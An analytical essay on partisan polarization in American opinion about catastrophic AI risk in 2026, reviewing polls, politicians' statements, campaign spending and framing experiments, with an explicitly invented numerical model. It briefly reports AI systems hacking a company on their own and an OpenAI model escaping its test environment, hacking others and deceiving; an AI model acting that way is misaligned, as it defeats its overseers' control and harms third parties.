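About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times reported that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, as one would expect on a valence issue. Respondents did not have to say how likely they thought a loss of control was or what they would give up to prevent it.

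In the same poll, the parties differed more about speed, although majorities of both (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) thought AI was developing too fast.

Most voters favored caution on AI even in polls that mentioned competition with China. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Democrats favored caution more than Republicans did, but majorities of both chose it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey that asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Most voters still wanted the rules. Republicans were less enthusiastic, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it.

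Politico asked about a pause in development, a much stronger measure. Harris voters favored it by 58% to 28%, but Trump voters only by 44% to 40%. Trump voters in particular also wanted to keep a lead over other countries, according to Politico's summary, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

A Trump voter can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose a pause, perhaps because a Chinese lead seems more dangerous. By September 2026, the trade-off with China was central to the debate. De Sio and Franklin expect parties at that point to stop competing in valence terms, meaning over who can best achieve a goal they all share.

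### Support for regulation

Republicans support AI regulation less than Democrats do, but many Republicans still want it. In the Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on these views after they accounted for ideology, race, education and other characteristics. This is weaker evidence that the parties agree than it seems, because party and ideology overlap. If liberals want more regulation than conservatives, a statistical model can attribute the difference to ideology even though most Democrats and most Republicans also differ in this way.

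The gap was larger in a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 14% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount. The margin of error on the 24-point gap is about 7 points, given the number of people from each party and the survey's weighting.

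ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* exaggerates in saying that the demand for regulation in this survey comes from the parties "in roughly equal measure". It also quotes Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist, who more reasonably calls concern about AI bipartisan and thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians will do.

Naming politicians makes the answers far more partisan. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues, but it was much larger than the gap on regulation itself.

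Confidence in government regulation also depends on who is in office. In 2024, with Biden as president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, this had fallen to 61% of Republicans and risen to 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. Answers to questions about government regulation therefore partly reflect how people feel about the current government.

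A rule that does not mention the government can be very popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Most Republicans must have agreed. Suppose Republicans, including independents who lean toward the party, make up 45% of adults. Even if all of the other 14% were Republicans, they would be only 31% of that group, and the remaining 69% would support the standards.

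### Why the gaps are hard to compare

In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Less than four months later, after Trump's remarks, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties on nearly the same question. The gap may have grown, but these two polls cannot show by how much because they used different samples and wording. Nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of the three main answers, while about a fifth of independents in YouGov's poll did not.

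Even if the difference in worry between the parties stays the same, the gap in their answers also depends on how strong a statement people are asked to accept. Suppose we could measure each person's worry as a number, and the numbers in each party followed the same bell curve, with the Democrats' curve shifted 0.4 standard deviations toward more worry (a standard deviation measures how widely people vary). If a statement is so mild that 85% of Republicans accept it, about 92% of Democrats will, a gap of 7 points. If 50% of Republicans accept it, 66% of Democrats will, a gap of 16 points. If it is so extreme that only 5% of Republicans accept it, about 11% of Democrats will, a gap of 6 points.

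This explains only part of the variation between polls. If Democrats were more worried than Republicans by as much as YouGov's September figures on "very serious" risks suggest, the Wisconsin question should have shown a gap of about 11 points, but the gap was 1 point. The rest of the difference could come from the subject of the question, the samples, or events between July and September.

Comparing answers within one poll avoids most of these problems. People in the ABC poll rated several possible consequences of AI on the same scale. The gap between the parties was 16 points on human extinction, 13 points on people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans saw a high risk), and 30 points on economic inequality (66% and 36%). In October 2026, extinction divided the parties about half as much as inequality, which is a traditional concern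 of the left.

### How concern changed sides

The best evidence of change is a poll question repeated over several years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives feared that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 3-point gap had become a 17-point gap in the other direction, almost entirely because liberals had become more worried. This is polarization in the sense used here, although between ideological groups rather than parties.

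Almost every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked more generally whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
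| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Republicans were clearly more worried about AI in general than Democrats when ChatGPT appeared, and Democrats overtook them only in 2025 or 2026. The gap in 2026 was half as large as in 2021. Neither party was therefore consistently more worried over these years. The difference between the parties' expectations about job losses also reversed.

The change in concern came mainly from people with strong ideological views. Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among other Democrats and Republicans. Zaller's theory predicts a similar pattern when party leaders begin to disagree, because people with firm ideological views usually follow politics more closely.

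Trump's return to office probably contributed, but it cannot explain the whole change, because Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points between 2023 and 2024. Pew conducted its 2026 survey in June, before party leaders argued openly about whether AI could kill everyone.

### What party leaders told voters in the fall of 2026

That argument began in September. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that another top scientist there put the probability of extinction above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight.

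Trump responded with a series of social media posts. In one, he attacked "the AI Hoax being perpetrated by the Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared it to their "Global Warming Scam", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). He also argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed an "orchestrated media campaign". Vice President JD Vance called the executives' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

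Trump's post was plainly wrong about who was worried. Musk, Altman and Amodei were not speaking for the Democratic Party, and on September 15 Steve Bannon joined Bernie Sanders at a Washington gathering, the Pro-Human Assembly, to demand laws that would slow AI down. The post could still give AI risk a party label. Climate change took decades to become a firmly partisan issue, but Trump invited Republicans to see AI risk that way immediately. Barber and Pope's experiment, in which many Republicans adopted whichever position they heard Trump held, suggests that some would.

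Democratic leaders took the other side. Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who lead the party in the House and Senate, called for urgent action. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation* reports that Barack Obama advised Democrats considering a run for president to develop a clear plan on AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI, a term Hindustan Times describes as vaguely defined.

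Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, did not repeat the word "hoax" but argued that hasty regulation would make the country "lose the race to China" and that AI companies should police themselves. A voter could accept this argument and still believe that AI is dangerous. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described Trump's approach as all gas and no brakes and considered agreement on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable.

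Some Republicans kept warning about AI. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after one of its AI systems hacked another company on its own. Bannon told the Pro-Human Assembly that the moment was a "hinge in history". Both had already attacked the industry over jobs, so their warnings fit a populism that Trump had not managed to suppress. But Bannon holds no office and Hawley is one senator, so Republicans who followed only their party's highest officials would mostly have heard that the danger was exaggerated or that regulation was more dangerous.

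Trump's own position then became less clear. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. He also met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

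Trump's emphasis had therefore moved from denying the danger to rejecting a remedy. That could matter a great deal for public opinion, because Republicans who believe the danger is a hoax have no reason to support any precaution, while those who have heard Trump accept guardrails might support testing or voluntary standards. Few polls from after November are available to show which message Republicans remember. In ABC's October poll, taken after the "hoax" posts, 24% of Republicans still saw a high risk of extinction, but the pollsters had not asked the same question before the posts, so the poll can't show whether the posts changed Republicans' views.

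### Laws and campaign money

Legislation on AI has been less partisan than the speeches. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. This is only weak evidence about the parties' views on catastrophic risk, because a senator could have voted to protect state laws on child safety or deepfakes without considering extinction. California and New York are among the states that have passed laws specifically on the most powerful AI systems. Democratic governors signed both laws, which require companies to report safety incidents.

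Political committees with opposing views on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms by November 6, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favor rapid development spent $27.9 million, and groups that Gage classifies as concerned with AI safety or AI populism spent $44.4 million.

The largest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Greg Brockman was funding opposition to regulation while OpenAI's chief executive was asking for more oversight. The network works through a separate committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its donors evidently want allies in both parties, since they would have little reason to fund both committees if they thought they could not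 win one party over.

Two committees on the populist side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. These results do not show how many votes the issue moved, because committees can choose opponents who are already likely to lose, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans in general.

They are also weak evidence of how much voters fear catastrophe. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, although very few had named AI as their top issue before the election. Many of those voters were probably thinking about data centers, since the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. People can vote against a data center because of noise or electricity prices without having an opinion on human extinction.

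### Posts on Bluesky and Truth Social

Politically active people may already treat hostility to AI as a sign of being on the left. An exploratory comparison of social media posts found that claims about AI on Bluesky, whose users lean left, were overwhelmingly negative. Claims on Truth Social, the network associated with Trump, varied much more, and many were favorable. The researchers collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, then used GPT-5 to extract claims from 10,000 posts on each network. On topics discussed on both networks, GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement.

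Those counts don't measure how far the two sides agree, because some points repeat each other and the model sometimes mistook a joke for a sincere claim. The Truth Social sample was also much smaller, and the researchers filtered it differently. Many people joined these networks because they disliked Twitter's politics, so they are more partisan than ordinary voters. Negative posts about AI may be about art or jobs rather than catastrophe. Bluesky probably does have almost no praise for AI, but the comparison cannot show that left-wing users fear extinction more than right-wing users do.

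### Which parts sound partisan

All the polls above measure partisan gaps, which are different from party labels. To test the label directly, researchers could show people a made-up candidate who warns that AI could cause human extinction and ask them to guess the candidate's party, as Theodoridis and co-authors did with other issues. Without such a test, we have to infer the label from what voters believe and what they have heard from politicians.

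The Democratic label is clearest on what to do about catastrophic AI risk. Democratic leaders have called for binding federal rules, and Trump continued to reject "robust regulation" even after he accepted that AI had dangers. Voters' answers mostly fit this pattern. Trump voters were almost evenly divided on a pause, and Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to think the government had done too little. But most people in both parties support independent safety standards, at least when no politician's name is attached to them.

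Wanting AI to develop more slowly is starting to be seen as a Democratic position too, although about half of Republicans also think it is moving too fast. Slowing development is close to a remedy for the risk, and Republican leaders usually respond to it with the same argument about China.

The danger itself has a weaker and newer party label. Republicans were nearly as worried as Democrats in April 2025, and about a quarter of them still saw a high risk of extinction after Trump's posts. But Trump has told his supporters which party to associate with the warning. Even without his posts, the danger would probably divide Americans somewhat, because liberals have become much more worried since 2023 while conservatives have not.

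The people giving the warning are the hardest to place by party. Most of the senior elected officials who call for urgent action are Democrats, but the best-known warnings of September came from people inside AI companies. Axios reported that Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic's reputation within one point of each other in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's reputation was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. A warning from Altman should therefore sound less Democratic than one from Schumer. But people may not trust it, since 74% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

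## Whether a labelled frame passes its division to catastrophic risk

An advocate who wants people to take catastrophic AI risk seriously might begin with a familiar harm, such as biased hiring software. One objection to this strategy is that Republicans may hear a Democratic complaint in the part about bias and reject the rest along with it. The objection rests on four premises:

1. The audience recognizes the frame's party label.
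2. It treats the label as a cue and changes its opinion.
3. The cue spills over from the labelled harm to catastrophic risk.
4. The support lost on one side matters more than the support gained on the other.

Research on race, health care and climate policy gives each premise some support. The evidence on AI is thinner, and no study has tested whether partisan division over a labelled harm spreads to catastrophic risk.

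### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an advocate gives a speech that links a labelled harm to catastrophic risk, and a pollster measures support for testing advanced AI systems before and after it. For party g, a simple model of the change in support is:

change = p_g + λ × c_g

Here p is the effect of the argument itself, c is the effect of the label on support for action against the labelled harm, and λ (lambda) is the share of c that carries over to catastrophic risk, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

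The numbers in this example are invented. The parties are equal in size, and 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support testing before the speech. The argument adds 4 points in both parties. The label adds 3 points among Democrats and subtracts 9 among Republicans, and half of each label effect spills over to support for testing. Support becomes 70 + 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 75.5% among Democrats and 60 + 4 − 0.5 × 9 = 59.5% among Republicans.

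Average support therefore rises from 65% to 67.5%, while the partisan gap grows from 10 points to 16. The speech looks successful if you see only the average, but it slightly reduces support among Republicans. The table shows how the result depends on λ.

| Share that spills over (λ) | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 64% | 69% | 10 |
| 4/9 | 75.3% | 60% | 67.7% | 15.3 |
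| 0.5 | 75.5% | 59.5% | 67.5% | 16 |
| 1 | 77% | 55% | 66% | 22 |

Republican support falls once λ exceeds 4/9, because the label then lowers support by more than the argument raises it. Average support stays above 65% even if the label's whole effect spills over (λ = 1). If the argument added only 1 point in each party, the average would fall once λ exceeded 1/3.

Whether the speech was a good idea also depends on what the advocate could have said instead. The same argument without the label would have raised the average to 69%. But a warning with no familiar example might persuade fewer people. If it added only 1 point in each party, the average would reach 66%. The labelled speech would then do better overall (67.5%) but worse among Republicans (59.5% against 61%).

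The parties may also differ in how much of the label's effect they carry over to catastrophic risk, and the argument may persuade one party more than the other. If the argument persuaded Democrats more, the gap between the parties would grow even if none of the label's effect carried over. Most experiments measure only the total change in support, so they cannot separate the argument's effect from the label's.

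### Recognizing the label and reacting to it

Theodoridis and co-authors found that Americans are fairly good at guessing which party goes with an established issue position, but there is still no similar test for AI harms. Algorithmic bias is probably the labelled harm people would most readily recognize as partisan, because Trump and the Justice Department have attacked laws against it by name. Job loss is the hardest to associate with one party, since both Sanders and Hawley warn about it, and its label might have almost no effect.

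People can also recognize a label without changing their minds. Nicholson found that naming a politician drove away the other party's supporters, but naming only the party did not. A phrase can become more powerful, however, if well-known politicians attack it for long enough. By the fall of 2021, when researchers asked 19,060 American adults about school lessons on race, Republican leaders had spent months using "critical race theory" to evoke many grievances, not all of them about race. The phrase led Republicans to oppose lessons that some of them might have supported if the lessons had been described as teaching about the legacies of racism.

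Such a phrase may be more than a party cue. *Critical Race Theory*, another survey experiment on lessons about race, suggests that the phrase may activate racial biases as well as partisan identity. It could therefore divide the parties partly because their supporters feel differently about the group it brings to mind. If "algorithmic discrimination" works this way, a Republican messenger might do little to improve its reception.

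Micah English and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Yale, tested in 2021 whether a racial frame changes support for policies that are not about race. The policies were a $15 minimum wage, forgiving $50,000 in student debt, looser zoning rules for housing, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reforms, according to Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*. Some participants read a neutral description. Others read an argument about economic class, racial justice or both, in words Democratic politicians had used, New York Magazine reported.

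The class argument raised average support by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, according to AlterNet's *The media grossly distorted a new study about Democrats and race* (2021). It raised the share of people in favor by 2.1 percentage points, while neither argument that mentioned race had a detectable effect, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the blog Jabberwocking. But AlterNet reported that the combined argument about race and class raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. As in the model, the gap between the parties grew while the average hardly moved.

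These effects are small, possibly because most Republicans already knew that Democrats backed policies such as Medicare for All. They would have learned little from a racial argument about whose policy it was. The same frame might have a larger effect on an issue with a weaker party label, such as catastrophic AI risk until recently.

Racial frames sometimes work. *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support* (2026) reports an experiment on messages about reducing reliance on prisons, with 2,320 randomly sampled voters in Los Angeles County. The most effective messages discussed both race and class, but their effect depended on voters' ethnic identity, racial resentment and personal contact with the criminal legal system. This is weak evidence about how a racial frame would affect Republicans' views on AI, because Los Angeles County is heavily Democratic and prison policy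 is more obviously connected with race than the minimum wage is.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied the content and source of a media message in a representative American survey. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation in the labor market, and the social effects of large language models. They then measured support for policies to regulate AI, using attitude questions and tasks that resemble real political behavior.

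Varying the topic and the source separately can show whether people react to racial bias as a subject or to whoever raises it, so the design is well suited to testing whether a frame works as a cue. It is less suited to testing spillover to catastrophic risk, which is not one of its three topics.

### Health care and President Obama

The clearest evidence of spillover comes from health care. *The Spillover of Racialization into Health Care* (Tesler, 2012) tested whether Americans' feelings about race had more effect on their views on health care once President Obama became its leading advocate. The main measure of those feelings was racial resentment, a scale based on four questions about topics such as Black people's work ethic and the effects of discrimination.

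In November 2009, Tesler reinterviewed 3,147 people from an earlier survey. Respondents in three randomly assigned groups considered the same two policies, guaranteed health care for all Americans and a government insurance plan that would compete with private plans. The first group read that "some people" had proposed them, the second that they were part of President Clinton's 1993 plan, and the third that they were President Obama's proposals.

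Among white respondents who read about Clinton, those with the most racial resentment supported the policies less than those with the least, by 23% of the support scale's range. Among those who read about Obama, the difference was 40%. Both figures account for party, ideology and views on taxes. Tesler found the same pattern using ratings of how hardworking and intelligent Black people are, a more direct measure than the resentment scale, which some political scientists say partly measures ordinary conservatism.

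Clinton and Obama are both Democrats, so their party cannot explain the result. Party and ideology also mattered no more in the Obama group than in the others. Tesler therefore showed that a division over race can pass from a politician to a policy, but not that the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew. Catastrophic risk could similarly divide people by their racial attitudes. If so, a pollster who compared only the two parties would miss part of the effect.

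Average support was not significantly higher in the Clinton group than in the Obama group. Attributing the plan to Obama lowered support among people with more racial resentment but raised it among racial liberals. In ordinary polls, support among Black Americans also rose, from 69% for Clinton's plan in 1993 and 1994 to 83% for Obama's in 2009 and 2010. Support among white Americans fell from 43% to 38%, so the racial gap grew from 26 points to 45.

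Tesler expected such a large spillover to be unusual. Few issues are as closely tied to one politician as health care was to Obama, whose name became the law's nickname. Americans' opinions about health care were also unstable before the debate, with a correlation of only 0.35 between the same people's answers in 2006 and 2008, which made them easier to change. In earlier surveys, racial attitudes had played little part in those opinions. On an issue that racial attitudes already divided, such as immigration, Obama's support might have had less effect.

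Opinions about catastrophic AI risk are probably unstable too, since few people think about it often. But an advocate who mentions biased software in one speech creates a much weaker connection than a president who promotes a plan for months. Trump's posts may also have limited any spillover by labelling catastrophic risk itself as Democratic. This suggests that a single speech would pass on only a small part of a label's effect, while a long campaign led by a famous politician could pass on much more.

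Spillover may also be reversible. Among Tesler's respondents, racial resentment was strongly related to views of the 2009 economic stimulus when the question mentioned Obama, but almost unrelated when the question said congressional Democrats had approved the stimulus. Changing who was associated with the policy therefore weakened the division, even though the party stayed the same.

### The Green New Deal's first four months

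The Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with economic and social reforms, went from obscurity to national prominence within four months. In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) treated this rise as a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers change what people hear.

Researchers surveyed about 1,000 registered voters about the Green New Deal in late 2018 and about 1,100 others in the spring of 2019, according to Courthouse News. In the first survey, 82% knew nothing about the plan. After reading a paragraph about clean electricity, better infrastructure and training for new jobs, 81% supported the idea, including 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. A Democrat introduced the plan in Congress in February 2019, and Republicans blocked it in the Senate in March. The share of voters who had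 heard of it rose from 17% to 58%, according to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019).

Democratic support hardly changed. The table shows Republican support, based on figures in Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*

| Republicans | Late 2018 | Spring 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative | 57% | 32% |
| Watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
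| Watch Fox News less often | 71% | 56% |

In the week before the Senate vote, Fox News broadcast more prime-time segments on the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined, and much of its coverage was hostile. But support also fell by 15 points among Republicans who seldom or never watched Fox News. The researchers acknowledge that regular viewers may follow politics more closely and also hear criticism elsewhere.

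Republicans may also have disliked what they learned about the plan's content. The first survey described clean energy and job training, while the later debate also covered health care, wages and housing. Some Republicans could have supported the energy proposals and opposed the larger plan without reacting to any party cue. The surveys cannot separate this from the effect of hearing Democrats promote the plan and Republicans attack it.

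A fall in support for the Green New Deal also doesn't prove that the division spread to climate change itself. To show that, researchers would need to find that Republicans who turned against the plan also became less worried about warming. Even that change could have had other causes, because the parties had already been moving apart on climate for two decades.

An AI package that combines bias, jobs and catastrophic risk might likewise poll well among Republicans while it is new, then lose many of them once party leaders take sides. A survey experiment conducted before then would not detect the later loss.

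### Gains and losses from climate packages

Even if a label spreads, the gains in one party could outweigh the losses in the other. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found this for several climate packages. In June and July 2019, they showed 2,476 Americans three pairs of randomly generated packages and asked which they preferred in each pair. The packages varied in social programs, economic programs, carbon taxes, costs and political sponsors.

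Every social and economic program made a package more popular overall. A job guarantee made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package that included one, affordable housing 11 points, unionized clean energy jobs 10 points and a $15 minimum wage 9 points. Republicans were roughly indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage, and there was no strong evidence that the economic programs put them off. But government-run health insurance and free college made Democrats more likely to choose a package and Republicans less likely.

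Cost mattered more than any of these programs. Raising a household's monthly energy bill by $55 instead of $10 made a package 21 points less popular. Republicans preferred packages with sponsors from both parties to those sponsored only by Democrats, while Democrats had no preference. An explicit party cue therefore had an effect even when people could see what each package contained.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In August and September 2021, they asked 2,521 Americans to rate four policies for reducing carbon emissions, using questions that named no party. A control group saw each policy alone. Four other groups saw each policy combined with a social justice measure, an economic measure, better infrastructure or a pause in new environmental regulations.

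The social justice measures included a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, and a rule awarding at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by members of these groups. The economic measures included higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments and a public health insurance option. The table shows average support, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). Except in the last column, it leaves out people who called themselves only somewhat liberal or conservative.

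| Emissions policies with | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | Change in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 | n/a |
| Social justice | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Infrastructure | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Pause in new regulations | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Social justice measures reduced support for the policies among conservatives without significantly raising it among liberals. The pause in regulations, which should have appealed to conservatives, reduced support among liberals without significantly raising it among conservatives. The pause significantly narrowed the gap between the two groups, but only by making the policies less popular with their supporters. Social justice measures widened the gap, though this effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08).

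Marshall and colleagues suggest that people weigh the part of a package they dislike more heavily than the part they like. If so, a package could easily lose more support on one side than it gains on the other. Liberals' support could have been higher, since 0.71 is only a little above "slightly support" on this scale.

The two studies' results probably differ in part because their methods did. Bergquist and colleagues made people choose one of two packages, so a popular benefit could help a package win even among people who disliked both. Marshall and colleagues let people oppose a package outright, which is closer to how voters judge a single bill. In both experiments, however, most economic additions did little to reduce support among Republicans or conservatives. By analogy, pairing catastrophic risk with job loss may be less likely to divide the parties than pairing it with racial bias,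 although the reaction to government health insurance and free college shows that an economic benefit can also divide them.

Neither experiment measured spillover, because participants in both judged whole packages. A conservative might rate a carbon tax lower when it comes with contracts reserved for minority-owned businesses, yet like the tax itself as much as before. A Republican could vote against an AI bill because it required reports broken down by race and still want the government to test whether AI systems can help with biological weapons. Removing the reports would win back that Republican's vote, but not the vote of one who had come to see the tests as a Democratic cause.

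How much a loss matters also depends on whose votes a policy needs. A party that controls a legislature can pass a law without the other party, as Colorado's Democrats did on insurance. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes, which usually means some from each party. In the invented example, the speech raised average support but would have made it slightly harder to find Republican votes for a federal law.

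### Messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that advocates should begin with familiar harms because warnings of extinction do not mobilize people. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk of human extinction). Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each, thinking about which would make them act, for example by signing a petition.

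Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is the only clear result by party that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. It matters because AI that helps someone build such a weapon is also a catastrophic risk, and messaging about this form of the risk seems to appeal more to the right.

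The ranking is good evidence about which subjects people find compelling, but it cannot show whether one subject affects opinions about another. No message combined a familiar harm with catastrophic risk, and no theme covered racial bias or censorship. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message's rank does not show how many people it would persuade.

Trippenbach and colleagues also use the word "spillover", but they mean that rules prompted by a familiar harm could later protect people from a catastrophe. For example, after a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide, politicians might require safety tests and independent audits, which regulators could then extend to more dangerous systems. They do not regard this as automatic, since a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots, or its opponents might portray it as a moral panic.

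If a familiar harm is enough to win support for such rules, voters may not need to believe in catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The participants supported six proposed safeguards, such as government tests and a means of shutting AI down, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

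The messages began with present problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy, and then turned to future catastrophes. In the first round, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the model's terms, the argument was more effective with liberals, which would widen the gap even if no party label spread from the present problems to catastrophic risk.

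For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the new message worked with men and women of both ideologies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific safeguards to the general idea of more regulation. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of these men favored a binding international agreement.

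The focus groups are encouraging for advocates who want to start with present harms, because conservatives did not reject the whole message. But no control group heard about catastrophic risk alone, so we cannot tell whether the present harms made the warning more or less convincing. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The improvement may therefore not have come from the Hugging Face incident alone.

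The present harms in these messages also had weak or mixed party labels. Engagious left out racial bias and political censorship, so there may have been little division to pass on to catastrophic risk. The groups met before Trump called AI risk a Democratic hoax in September, so conservatives might react differently now.

In a related randomized trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), Wang, an economist at Villanova University, planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask what they expect from AI. One group would then think about its economic identity, another about its cultural identity, and a third about neither. Everyone would divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI, and give opinions on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The trial was due to end on November 1, 2026, and its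 registration includes no results.

Wang's design could show whether people judge AI differently when they think of themselves in different ways, such as workers or members of a cultural group. That would help explain why warnings about jobs and discrimination appeal to different people. But none of the outcomes concern catastrophic risk, and a person's identity is not the same as the party label on a message.

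The trial is also too small to detect moderate differences between groups. With 800 participants, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations in how two identity groups respond. On a yes-or-no question with 65% support, this is about 23 percentage points. Spillover moved the parties apart by only 6 points in the invented example, so an effect of that size could still exist even if Wang finds no significant difference.

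### The missing test

Evidence on race, health care and climate makes spillover to catastrophic AI risk plausible, but only an experiment on AI could show how large it is. The experiment would need to give two groups the same warning about catastrophe and the same example of a harm, changing only the label. One version might call the harm "algorithmic discrimination" and the other "unfair errors in hiring software". Researchers would then ask about hiring software and catastrophic risk separately, so that dislike of one policy did not count as dislike of the other.

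Suppose the labelled words lowered Republicans' support for action on hiring software by 9 points and their support for tests to prevent catastrophe by 4.5 points. The estimate of λ for Republicans would be 4.5 / 9, or 0.5. A third group that heard only the warning about catastrophe would show whether adding the hiring example raised support for the tests, and a fourth group that heard nothing would show whether the warning itself raised it.

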